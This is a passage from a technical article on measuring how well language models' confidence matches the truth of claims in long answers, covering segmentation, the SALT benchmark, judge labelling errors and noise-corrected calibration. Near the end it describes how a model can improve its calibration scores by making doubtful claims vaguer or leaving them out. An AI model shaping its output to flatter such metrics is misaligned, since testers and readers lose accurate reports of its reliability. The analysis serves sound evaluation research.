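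Support from other answers changed least. This is probably because fewer of the other answers support all of a unit when it contains more information, so support falls automatically. For the second method, the model picked a phrase from a list running from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". This method had much higher error on sentences, as expected if the model does not lower its confidence enough when a unit contains several claims.

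The third method turns each unit into a question and checks how often the model repeats exactly the same answer. Its confidences were far too low for many claims. Only 21% of GPT-4o's claims were false, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.21 of the method's ECE of 0.44 on those claims, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Low confidences are better calibrated for sentences, simply because fewer sentences are true. The method's Brier score on GPT-4o's sentences was 0.25, no better than giving every sentence the same confidence of 0.53.

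Short claims also turn into poor questions, because several answers may be correct. In an example from Bouchard and colleagues, the claim is "Katherine Ryan was an actor", but a model asked for her profession could correctly answer comedian or writer. The original sentence lists all her professions, so the full list is the only complete answer. In this case, splitting the sentence changes the confidence as well as the label.

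Comparing Brier scores across different units can mislead because the base rate changes. For GPT-4o's biographies, confidence based on support from other answers had a Brier score of 0.19 on claims and 0.27 on sentences. But always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.165 on claims and 0.249 on sentences, so the change in base rate accounts for almost the whole difference.

The confidence scores also separated correct from incorrect claims better than they separated correct from incorrect sentences. When the scores were based on support from other answers, the AUROC on biographies was 0.72 to 0.79 for claims and 0.65 to 0.72 for sentences. Less reliable sentence labels may explain some of this gap. When GPT-4o regraded samples of both, it agreed with the original judge on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. The two tests also covered slightly different material,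 because Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims but kept every sentence.

Two of the researchers checked the segmentation by hand. Of 410 claims, 409 matched the original answer and 13 needed more context to be understood. Only three claims were missing. They did not count repeats, and their prompt contained the overlapping claims about Collins. A segmenter can do well on all three checks and still produce repeated claims that cause some errors to be counted several times.

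### SALT: exact labels at two unit sizes

Amit and colleagues avoid the problems of segmentation and judging by using tasks with only one correct output. Their benchmark, SALT, has six main tasks:

| Task | What the model must write | Outputs | Small units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The matching letter for each letter of a DNA string | 300 | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every element of one matrix times every element of another | 300 | 8,618 |
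| First-order logic | The truth value of each variable it can deduce | 400 | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 148 | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |

The benchmark generates new problems automatically, so models can't have memorised the answers. The average DNA output has almost 100 units, while the average matrix product has fewer than three. Amit and colleagues compute each score separately for each task and average the results, which prevents the DNA task from dominating.

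An atom is the smallest unit with a meaning of its own, such as a matrix element. A line is a group of atoms, such as a matrix row. A program compares each atom or line with the correct one in the same position and accepts only an exact match. For example, if the correct element is 135, both 13 and −135 are wrong.

Matching by position can count one omission as many errors. Suppose a model should list 20 different words but leaves out the third. All 19 words it wrote belong in the list, but the program marks the last 17 wrong because each is one place too early. Aligning the two lists first would avoid this, and Amit and colleagues found that alignment raised measured accuracy, especially on the logic task. They still matched by position for their main results because a correct value in the wrong place can be a real error, for example in a matrix. Even with exact labels, the share of correct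 units depends on how the tester matches them.

The tested models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the confidences came mainly from token probabilities. With all outputs pooled, AUROC was clearly higher for lines than for atoms, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was small for DNA and large for the word lists. Amit and colleagues do not claim to fully explain the difference. One possible reason is that longer units tend to have both a higher risk of error and a lower sum of token log probabilities, which was the best score for ranking. The sum could therefore rank lines partly by length.

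The running example shows how larger units can make ranking easier. One can treat each answer as a single unit that is true only if all ten of its claims are, with the mean confidence of those claims as its confidence. The three error-free answers then have confidences of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.87, and no other answer exceeds 0.85, so the AUROC rises from 0.69 to 1. But calibration becomes very poor, because the mean confidence is 0.81 and only 30% of the answers are entirely true.

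In SALT, by contrast, ECE changed little with unit size. It was slightly lower for atoms on average, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six tasks, DNA translation and words collection. Amit and colleagues rescaled the confidences before computing ECE, and the method that lowered it most was binned recalibration, fitted on separate data. Fitting this correction separately for atoms and lines would lower both errors, regardless of the original confidences. The result therefore shows that a tester can recalibrate confidences at either size, but not that raw confidences stay calibrated when the unit size changes.

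Without rescaling, the ECE of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of the output to above 0.5 near the end. A segmenter that extracts more claims from the end of an answer than from the beginning could therefore raise the ECE, at least in tasks like these.

### How earlier errors affect later ones

The effect of splitting or joining claims depends on how their errors are related, and SALT allows a controlled test of this. In the raw results, once 15% of the earlier atoms were wrong, the next atom was correct only about half the time. That alone doesn't show that errors cause more errors, since a hard problem can lead to mistakes throughout.

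Amit and colleagues therefore edited the models' own DNA outputs. They replaced some correct atoms with wrong ones, or wrong ones with correct ones, and had the model write the next atom again. Each correct DNA atom depends only on the input, so the edits did not change the right answer. Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct next atom by 23 percentage points on average, while fixing errors raised it by 12 points. The correctness of the whole output so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten atoms.

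Longer outputs were also less accurate when the share of earlier errors stayed the same, but 95% of that decline had occurred by about the 67th atom. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, so this part of the result is only a correlation.

If prose behaves similarly, joined claims will be true more often than independence predicts.

### Accuracy and ranking in reasoning models

Amit and colleagues also compared models trained to reason before answering with otherwise identical models without this training, scoring only the final answers. The reasoning models were far more accurate and had a lower ECE, but their confidences ranked correct units above incorrect ones less reliably.

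The paper's evidence supports the direction of these effects, but their size is unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures. Its main text reports that reasoning improved ECE by 60.8% and lowered AUROC by 23.3%. An appendix gives median changes of about 16% and 5% for reasoning models alone, and about 21% and 11.6% for reasoning models that were also instructed to think step by step. A 23.3% drop would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.61, while a 5% drop would lower it to 0.76.

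Further analysis suggests that the lower ECE came from higher accuracy. After allowing for accuracy, the researchers found no significant difference in calibration between reasoning models and the others. Higher accuracy went with a lower ECE among 34 models that got less than 60% of units right, but with a higher ECE among 16 models above that level.

### Do matrices and DNA strings tell us about prose?

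SALT's main advantage is that it rules out segmentation and judging errors, which is hard to do in prose. The finding that models make more errors after their own errors seems likely to apply to prose, because a model writing a biography also builds on what it has already written.

A model writing a biography can also leave out a fact it is unsure of or word it in different ways, but it can't do either with a matrix element in SALT. SALT's prompts contain all the information the model needs, whereas a biography's subject may be obscure. Most of the model's errors on SALT are therefore errors of computation or attention, not gaps in knowledge.

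Amit and colleagues checked whether the sources of confidence that worked best on SALT also worked best on other tests. With lines as the unit, the SALT rankings correlated with those on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, at 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, was weak, and neither comparison involves long prose.

Bouchard and colleagues found better ranking, measured by AUROC, for small units of prose, but Amit and colleagues found it for large units of structured output. The studies used different tasks and different sources of confidence, so they don't show which difference matters. Neither finding will necessarily hold for a new data set.

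### Testing sensitivity to the cut

Since no segmentation is uniquely correct, a tester should measure how much the result depends on it:

1. Choose a segmenter before seeing any scores, and save its prompt, the model version and the full list of claims. The same prompt can give a different list the next time, so all later calculations should use the saved one.
2. Check a sample by hand for claims that misstate the answer, lack necessary context, or repeat one another.
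3. Cut the same answers with a second segmenter that makes clearly different choices, such as keeping dates and other qualifiers inside the claim.
4. Obtain confidences and labels for the new claims with the same method and the same judge.
5. Report every score for both lists, along with the number of claims and the share true.

Suppose the second segmenter split each claim at 0.95 in the running example into two, and each error fell in only one of the halves. The tester would then report an ECE of 0.090 for the first segmenter's 100 claims and 0.043 for the second's 150. The range between these scores is not a confidence interval, because two segmenters don't cover every reasonable way to divide the answers into claims, and each score also varies by chance. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the tester can resample whole answers and recompute both scores on each resample.

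If the aim is to compare methods, their ranking under each way of segmenting the text matters more than the size of their scores. For GPT-4o's biographies, confidence based on the phrases the model chose had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 on claims, while confidence based on identical answers to a question had an ECE of 0.44. On sentences, the ranking reversed, with ECEs of 0.28 for the phrases and 0.09 for the identical answers.

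## How labelling errors change the result

Every score so far has assumed that the judge is always right. In practice a judge sometimes accepts a false claim or rejects a true one. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge calls a false claim true, and $b$ the probability that it calls a true claim true. A perfect judge has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If a share $m$ of the claims in a group is really true, the judge correctly accepts $bm$ of the group and wrongly accepts another $a(1-m)$. The observed share true is therefore

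$$s = bm + a(1-m) = a + (b-a)m$$

Suppose $a$ = 0.15 and $b$ = 0.95. The table applies the formula to the running example, and to a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and group sizes:

| Confidence | Claims | Calibrated model, real share | Calibrated model, observed | Running example, real share | Running example, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
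| 0.75 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.084 |

The judge's errors alone give the calibrated model an ECE of 0.028. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out when $a(1-m) = (1-b)m$, which here happens at a share of $m = 0.75$. The errors lower the measured share above that point and raise it below, so the model looks overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence. A tester who adjusted the confidences to match these labels would make a calibrated model miscalibrated by 0.028.

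In the running example, labelling errors barely change the ECE, but they do change the gaps between confidence and accuracy that it averages. Overconfidence grows from 0.11 to 0.13 at a confidence of 0.95 and falls from 0.10 to 0.04 at 0.55. The errors are also hard to detect from the base rate, because the judge wrongly accepts about four claims and wrongly rejects about four, so the observed rate is 0.73 instead of 0.72.

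Resolution changes much more. Labelling errors multiply every difference between groups by $b - a$, or 0.8, so the squared differences are multiplied by 0.64 and resolution falls from 0.0219 to 0.0140. The Brier skill score drops from 0.065 to 0.025.

Using more claims does not remove this bias. With 100 claims, chance alone gives a calibrated model an average ECE of 0.05, which hides the effect of the judge's errors. With 10,000 claims, chance would contribute only about 0.005, and most of the observed ECE would come from the judge's errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that averaging several judges' labels or taking a majority vote does not generally remove the bias. If three judges with the rates above made independent errors, a majority vote would cut the calibrated model's false ECE from 0.028 to 0.010, but if all three always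 made the same mistakes, it would stay at 0.028.

### Random errors and AUROC

Label errors that are unrelated to confidence pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let $t$ be the share of claims labelled true that really are true, and $f$ the share of claims labelled false that really are false. In a random pair of one claim labelled true and one labelled false, both labels are right with probability $tf$, and the claim labelled true then has the higher confidence with probability $A$, the real AUROC. With probability $(1-t)(1-f)$ both labels are wrong, and that chance is $1-A$. In all other pairs the two claims are both true or both false, so the chance is 0.5. Adding these up gives the observed AUROC, $A'$:

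$$A' - 0.5 = (t + f - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

If half of the claims are true and a random 10% of the labels are wrong, $t$ and $f$ are both 0.9. An AUROC of 0.80 then falls to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74. In general, if $e$ of the $N$ labels in such a balanced test are wrong, the AUROC moves by about

$$\frac{e}{N}\,|2A - 1|$$

which is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 in this case. For the running example and the judge above, $t$ is 0.94 and $f$ is 0.87, and the AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.65.

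Labelling errors lower the measured AUROC more when nearly all the claims are true. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims are true, and a judge mislabels 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. It labels about 48 true claims and about 48 false ones as false, so half of the claims labelled false are true. An AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.65. The judge is right 95% of the time, but so is the tested model, so the judge makes about as many mistakes as the model does. Amit and colleagues cite this kind of noise as a reason for using tasks with exact labels.

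### Errors that depend on confidence

When labelling errors are random, $t$ and $f$ depend only on the labels, so every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor and the best method still ranks first on average. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this no longer holds when the labelling errors are related to the confidences.

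Their main example is answer length. They tested eight sources of confidence on short factual questions, with four models and four data sets, and labelled the answers in seven ways. One common way is to call an answer correct if its word overlap with a reference answer is above some threshold. Some overlap measures penalise extra words, so they may mark a long but correct answer as wrong. The product of the token probabilities, when used as a confidence score, also falls with every extra word. A long answer then gets both a low confidence and a label of 0 because of its length, and the method appears to have spotted an error. Under such labels, answer length alone competed well with real measures of uncertainty. When language models assigned the labels, length ranked last.

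To find out which labels were reliable, Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers. Labels from language-model judges matched the human labels most closely, while most of the word-overlap and similarity measures did poorly, partly because the usual thresholds did not suit the data. The researchers recommend using language-model judges, but only after checking them against human labels on the task at hand.

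They did not test claims from long answers, where the same bias could easily occur. Claims differ in length too, and some confidence scores for them, such as claim-conditioned probability, are also products. A longer claim also contains more details that the judge might fail to find in its sources.

A judge can also share the tested model's false beliefs. Suppose that the judge in the running example makes only one kind of mistake, which is to accept four of the eight false claims at 0.95 because it has learned the same misinformation as the tested model. This judge is right about 96 of the 100 claims, compared with about 92 for the judge with random errors, but its labels are more flattering:

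| Labels | Wrong labels | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.090 | 0.69 |
| Random errors, $a$ = 0.15 and $b$ = 0.95 | about 8 | 0.084 | 0.65 |
| Four confident errors accepted | 4 | 0.050 | 0.76 |

The risk is greatest when the tested model judges its own claims. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model for both labels and confidences could inflate the results, though they expect the effect to be limited if the judge makes few errors. The table suggests that even a few errors can be enough to inflate the results if they all fall on confident claims.

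### How often judges are wrong

Srey and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to judge claims from biographies, and two of the researchers labelled a sample of the same claims with the help of web searches:

| Language of the biographies | Claims | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 88.1% | 75.7% |
| German | 71 | 88.7% | 85.9% |
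| Hindi | 71 | 100% | 83.1% |

The human labellers read the German and Hindi claims in machine translation. Each row covers only eight biographies, so the figures are rough. If the English claims were independent, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be from 67% to 84%. The judge also had the option to answer "uncertain", which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the English result is a reason not to assume that a strong recent model is a reliable judge.

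How much labelling errors distort a calibration score depends on which errors the judge makes, so the distortion can't be worked out from agreement alone. For the calibrated model above, a judge with $a$ = 0.15 and $b$ = 0.95 gets 6.9% of the labels wrong and produces a false ECE of 0.028. If a judge made just as many errors but all of them were rejections of true claims, the false ECE would be 0.069, because none of the errors would offset one another.

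A larger study gives enough detail to work out both rates. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, labelled claims in answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, without consulting any outside source. The model wrote 20 more answers to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether each of those answers supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The share of contradictions among the answers that took a position served as the claim's uncertainty. To check these labels, five people judged 2,000 claims in total and had to cite an outside source for every verdict. If a claim counts as true when its uncertainty is below 0.5, the percentages in the study imply roughly these numbers:

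| | People call it true | People call it false |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic label true | 1,562 | 147 |
| Automatic label false | 65 | 226 |

The automatic labels matched the people's verdicts for 89.4% of the claims, but labelling every claim true would have matched 81%. The labels correctly marked 1,562 of the 1,627 true claims as true, so $b$ is 0.96, and wrongly marked 147 of the 373 false claims as true, so $a$ is 0.39. If those errors were unrelated to confidence, a calibrated model with the running example's confidences would appear to have an ECE of 0.06. The running example would look underconfident at 0.75 and 0.55, where it is actually overconfident.

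The misses are related to confidence, however. Zhang and colleagues point out that their labels, like confidences based on agreement, miss any false claim that the model repeats in every answer. At the extreme, if a tester used the same 20 answers for both the confidence and the label, the AUROC would be exactly 1. Measured against the people's verdicts, the same confidences have an AUROC of about 0.85, if we treat claims in the same fifth of the uncertainty range as tied.

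This bias probably affected the study's own comparisons. Against the automatic labels, SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares an answer with other sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.81, while a measure based on token probabilities had 0.60. On the claims that people had checked, the token measure did better. Discarding the least confident 20% of claims reduced the share that were false from 18.6% to 15.2% with the token measure and to 16.1% with SelfCheckGPT. The two tests used different claims and different scores, so the reversal could have other causes, but the automatic labels were made from sampled answers and would therefore be likely to favour a method that compares sampled answers.

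Error rates measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic judges on 14 sets of human-labelled claims. The judges had to decide whether a given document supports a claim, which is narrower than whether the claim is true. Two of the best were GPT-4 Turbo, since superseded, and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model made for this task. Averaged over all the sets, their accuracy was almost identical. These are their error rates on three sets of claims from chatbots' answers:

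| Claims | Judge | $a$ | $b$ | $b - a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck-GPT | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.145 | 0.744 | 0.599 |
| FactCheck-GPT | MiniCheck | 0.093 | 0.647 | 0.554 |
| LFQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.931 | 0.659 |
| LFQA | MiniCheck | 0.214 | 0.918 | 0.704 |
| ExpertQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.469 | 0.685 | 0.216 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.332 | 0.532 | 0.200 |

On ExpertQA, labels from either judge would preserve only about 4% to 5% of a model's resolution. Newer judges probably make fewer errors, but a tester can't assume that a judge will have the same error rates on a different data set.

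Small errors in labelling claims also grow when a test labels whole answers. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's share of unsupported claims by 13 percentage points, and the share of its summaries with at least one unsupported claim by 30 points. Wrong rejections of true claims also add up. A judge with $b$ = 0.95 and independent errors would accept all ten claims in an entirely true answer only 60% of the time.

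### Correcting the labels

If a tester knows $a$ and $b$, the formula for the observed share can be solved for the real one. Hanada and Futami build their noise-corrected ECE on this idea. They start with single labels. If $\tilde{y}$ is the judge's label for a claim, the corrected label is

$$u = \frac{\tilde{y} - a}{b - a}$$

With $a$ = 0.15 and $b$ = 0.95, a claim that the judge accepts gets a corrected label of 0.85 / 0.8 = 1.0625, and a claim that it rejects gets −0.15 / 0.8 = −0.1875. These labels are not probabilities, but they average to the correct value for both true and false claims. The judge accepts 95% of true claims, so their average label is 0.95 × 1.0625 − 0.05 × 0.1875 = 1. It accepts 15% of false claims, so their average label is 0.15 × 1.0625 − 0.85 × 0.1875 = 0.

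The tester then computes the binned ECE from the corrected labels. At a confidence of 0.95 in the running example, the observed share of 0.822 becomes (0.822 − 0.15) / 0.8 = 0.84, which is the real share. If several judges have labelled each claim, the tester corrects each judge's labels with that judge's rates and takes a weighted average, giving more weight to judges whose corrected labels vary less.

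The correction makes the result noisier because it divides by $b - a$. With 50 claims at 0.95 confidence, the standard error of the share of true claims is 0.052 with exact labels and 0.068 with corrected ones, so the tester needs about 70% more claims for the same precision. With a judge as weak as those on ExpertQA, the correction would multiply the noise in the observed share by about five.

### Estimating the error rates without true labels

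The tester usually doesn't know $a$ and $b$, and can't work them out from one judge's labels. A judge that accepts 73% of claims could be accurate on a mostly true set or lenient on a set with more false claims. Hanada and Futami use the overlap between judges instead.

With two judges, they split the claims into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group. Suppose a second judge with $a$ = 0.10 and $b$ = 0.90 also labels the running example, and the judges' errors are independent. The groups are the claims at 0.95, of which 84% are true, and all the others, of which 60% are true. The tester sees only these shares:

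| Group | Judge 1 accepts | Judge 2 accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.95 | 0.822 | 0.772 | 0.721 |
| Lower confidences | 0.630 | 0.580 | 0.519 |

These six numbers are enough to find the six unknowns, which are $a$ and $b$ for each judge and the real share true in each group:

1. For each judge, subtract the share accepted in the lower group from the share in the upper group. Both differences are 0.192. Each equals that judge's $b - a$ times the difference between the groups' real shares.
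2. In each group, subtract the product of the judges' separate shares from the share that both accept. This gives 0.721 − 0.822 × 0.772 = 0.086 and 0.519 − 0.630 × 0.580 = 0.154. If the errors are independent, this excess agreement equals $m(1-m)$ times both judges' values of $b - a$.
3. Divide each excess by 0.192 × 0.192. The judges' rates cancel, which leaves two equations with only the two real shares unknown. If both judges are better than guessing, the only solution is 0.84 and 0.60.
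4. Work back to the rates. For judge 1, $b - a$ = 0.192 / (0.84 − 0.60) = 0.8, and $a$ = 0.822 − 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.15.

These are expected values, and results from a real sample would vary around them. With 50 claims in each group, the difference of 0.192 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the method needs far more claims than the running example has. The method also fails if both groups have the same share of true claims, because it would then divide by zero.

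The confidence groups are unnecessary with three judges. The judges' verdicts on a claim can form eight patterns, from three acceptances to three rejections, and the frequencies of these patterns determine all six error rates and the base rate. The calculation uses a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. A computer starts with guesses at how likely each claim is to be true, estimates each judge's error rates from those guesses, updates the guesses from the error rates, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

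Hanada and Futami prove a limit on how far the noise-corrected ECE can be from the true one. For one judge with estimated rates $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$, $B$ bins and $n$ claims, the error is, with probability $1 - \eta$, at most

$$\underbrace{Lh}_{\text{binning}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\hat{b}-\hat{a}}\sqrt{\frac{2(B\ln 2+\ln(2/\eta))}{n}}}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\frac{\max(|\hat{a}-a|,\,|\hat{b}-b|)}{\hat{b}-\hat{a}}}_{\text{wrong error rates}}$$

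The first term covers opposite calibration errors that cancel within a bin. It depends on $h$, the width of the widest bin, and $L$, the fastest rate at which the calibration gap changes with confidence. It is zero if every confidence value has its own bin. The second term shrinks as the test grows. It is a cautious limit, too loose to be much use for small tests. With three bins and 95% certainty, it is 0.42 for 100 claims and 0.04 for 10,000. The third term shrinks only if the estimates of $a$ and $b$ improve. A tester who took $a$ to be 0.10 when it was 0.15 could be off by 0.06, however many claims the test contained.

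### What the experiments found

In simulations with three annotators, Hanada and Futami found that estimated error rates worked almost as well as the real ones. Because of chance variation, the average estimated ECE of a perfectly calibrated predictor was still 0.013 with 8,000 examples, even when they used all of the examples both to estimate the error rates and to compute the ECE.

A second experiment used the corrected labels to recalibrate predictors on four public data sets. The researchers hid the original labels, simulated two to four annotators who made random errors, and recalibrated with bins, either directly on the averaged annotations or on corrected labels. The original labels of separate test examples then showed the real ECE:

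| Data set | Before | Recalibrated on uncorrected labels | Recalibrated on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| CreditDefault | 8.4% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| HMDA | 6.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| MEPS | 10.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

On three of the four data sets, recalibrating on uncorrected labels was worse than not recalibrating. Even with corrected labels, temperature scaling raised the ECE on MEPS from 10.7% to 12.1%. The simulated annotators behaved exactly as the correction method assumes, so these results show how well it works when its assumptions hold.

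The last experiment used labels from real annotators who had classified photographs, which the researchers grouped into animals and vehicles. Recalibrating on the uncorrected annotations lowered the ECE measured against those annotations but raised it against the reference labels. Recalibrating on corrected labels did the opposite. The noise-corrected ECE, computed without the reference labels, moved in the same direction as the ECE measured against them. This is encouraging because the annotators' errors were not guaranteed to be independent, but the result comes from a single data set with an easy question.

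### Do model judges meet the assumptions?

The correction assumes that a judge's error rates depend only on whether the claim is true, and not on the confidence assigned to it. Model judges probably violate this assumption. Godbole and Jia found that for summaries and long answers, their judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording came mostly from the document, and tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. Unusual wording can also lower token probabilities, so if a test uses those probabilities as confidences, wrong rejections could be more common among the less confident claims.

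For example, the judge that accepts four confident false claims has overall rates of $a$ = 4/28 and $b$ = 1. Correcting its labels with these rates restores the ECE to 0.090, but only because the ECE here equals the mean confidence minus the base rate. The gaps at the individual confidence levels are still wrong. The corrected overconfidence is 0.04 instead of 0.11 at a confidence of 0.95, and 0.19 instead of 0.10 at a confidence of 0.55.

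To estimate unknown error rates, the method also needs judges whose errors are independent once we know whether the claim is true. This condition may fail because language models learn from much of the same text, and two judges may read the same misleading search result. In the extreme case, if a tester ran one judge twice and got identical verdicts, the four-step calculation would give $a$ = 0 and $b$ = 1, because it treats all the excess agreement as evidence of accuracy. Judges that share only some of their mistakes would also tend to look more accurate than they are.

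Godbole and Jia offer indirect evidence on whether judges make errors independently. They compared the claims that GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck called unsupported. On five of the 14 data sets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. Different models therefore don't simply repeat each other's verdicts, but their errors could still be far from independent. A tester needs true labels to check independence directly, by comparing how often two judges make the same mistake with the product of their separate error rates.

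The remaining requirement, that judges accept true claims more often than false ones, is easy to meet. Even the judges on ExpertQA did so.

### Checking a sample by hand

A tester who has true labels for some of the claims doesn't need to infer the error rates from several judges. People can label a random sample, and the tester can count how often the judge was wrong. The sample has to come from the test itself. Godbole and Jia took MiniCheck's error rates from one system's claims and used them to correct its estimates for five others, with the same formula as for the corrected label. They repeated this with each system as the source of the rates. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of unsupported claims:

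| Source of the claims | No correction | Correction with $a$ and $b$ | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Web questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Business descriptions (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

Correcting with borrowed rates made the estimates worse on three of the four sets. The worst results came from borrowing from the most accurate system, because it had made too few unsupported claims to measure $a$ reliably. On the news summaries, using its rates raised the error from 4.5 to 65.6 points.

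MiniCheck gives each claim a score, and Godbole and Jia adjusted the threshold for accepting a claim until the overall share of unsupported claims matched the human labels. This worked on all four sets, but it is not enough for a calibration test. It makes wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally common, which corrects the base rate but not the share of claims that are true at each confidence level. The judge with $a$ = 0.15 and $b$ = 0.95 already estimates the running example's base rate to within 0.01, but it still removes a third of the resolution.

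It is safer to correct each confidence group separately, without using the error rates. Suppose a large test has 2,000 claims at a confidence of 0.95, and the judge accepts 1,644 of them, or 82.2%. People check a random 200, of which the judge accepted 164. They find that 5 of the accepted claims are false and 9 of the 36 rejected claims are true, so 168 of the 200 are true. The judge's share was too low by 4/200, or 0.02, in this sample, and adding 0.02 to its share for the whole group gives a corrected share of 0.842. The standard error is about 0.02, compared with 0.026 from the 200 human labels alone.

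This works even if the judge's errors depend on confidence or the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model, provided that the sample within each group is random. The sample should also include claims from many answers, because errors cluster within answers.

A random sample of a very accurate model's claims contains few false ones. If 5% of the claims are false and the judge accepts 15% of those, estimating $a$ with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 50 false claims, and so about 1,000 human labels. A tester can save work by having people check every claim the judge rejected and only a random sample of those it accepted. The sampled claims then have to be weighted to represent the accepted claims that nobody checked. If people check one in ten accepted claims, each error they find there counts as ten.

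Human labels contain errors as well. The two people in the study by Srey and colleagues disagreed on 12% of the English claims, so at least one of them was wrong each time. Zhang and colleagues had only one person check each claim, which leaves no way to measure disagreement. Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, and a third can settle any disagreements.

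## Comparing models that write different claims

Two models that answer the same question write different claims, so a tester who scores each model on its own claims gives them different tests. One model may score better only because its claims are easier to judge.

Suppose model A writes the 100 claims in the running example. Model B writes the same 100 with the same confidences, but adds ten easy claims to each answer, such as "Marie Curie was a scientist". All 100 added claims are true, and B gives each a confidence of 0.99.

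| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 200 |
| Share true | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| ECE, one bin per confidence value | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Brier score | 0.189 | 0.094 |
| Brier skill score | 0.065 | 0.217 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.87 |

B does better on every score, but its confidences in the 100 shared claims are identical to A's. With either model, a shared claim given 0.95 confidence has a 16% chance of being wrong. B's ECE is lower because the easy claims, which make up half of the test, have a gap of only 0.01. With ten bins it falls further, because the claims at 0.99 share a bin with those at 0.95, and the slight underconfidence at 0.99 offsets some of the overconfidence at 0.95.

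The Brier skill score does not correct for this, because it compares the model with a constant forecast of the base rate, which a model can beat just by separating the easy claims from the rest. For B, the base rate is 0.86, so the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204, and the skill score is 1 − 0.0943 / 0.1204 = 0.217. Always stating 0.86 is a poor forecast for B because half of the claims are certain to be true and the other half are true 72% of the time.

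This problem also arises in weather forecasting. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where nobody can predict the weather from day to day. Temperatures vary around a mean above zero on one island and below zero on the other. The forecasts are random draws from each island's usual weather, so they have no skill. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, the skill score for "above zero" rose as the difference between the two means grew. If the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, a forecaster who always states the local rate gets a pooled skill score of 0.46.

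Hamill and Juras prefer to analyse each climate separately. When a single number is needed, one of their options is to give each group its own reference forecast. For B, the reference Brier score is 0.2016 for the original claims and 0 for the easy ones, and the average is 0.1008. The skill score is then 1 − 0.0943 / 0.1008 = 0.064, almost the same as A's. This method works only if the tester can tell which claims are easy before looking at the labels.

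### Vaguer claims and missing claims

A model can also make its test easier by changing or dropping its most doubtful claims. Suppose it replaces each of the 20 claims at 0.55 confidence with a vaguer one, such as "Curie died in France" instead of "Curie died in Paris". It gives the new claims a confidence of 0.95, and 19 of them are true. Or suppose it leaves the 20 claims out.

| Change to the running example | Claims | ECE | Brier | Brier skill | AUROC |
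|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.090 | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.69 |
| Claims at 0.55 made vaguer | 100 | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.62 |
| Claims at 0.55 left out | 80 | 0.088 | 0.171 | −0.023 | 0.60 |

Both changes improve the ECE and the Brier score but lower the skill score and the AUROC. Most of the model's resolution came from the contrast between the claims at 0.55 and the others. Without the claims at 0.55, the model's confidences do slightly worse than stating 0.79 for every remaining claim.

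Neither change is necessarily bad for the reader. Replacing "Curie died in Paris" with "Curie died in France" turns a false claim into a true one, and many readers would rather a model left out a claim that is about as likely to be false as true. But either change can remove detail that a reader wanted, such as the town where Curie died, and none of these scores measures that loss.

### When a model trains on the score

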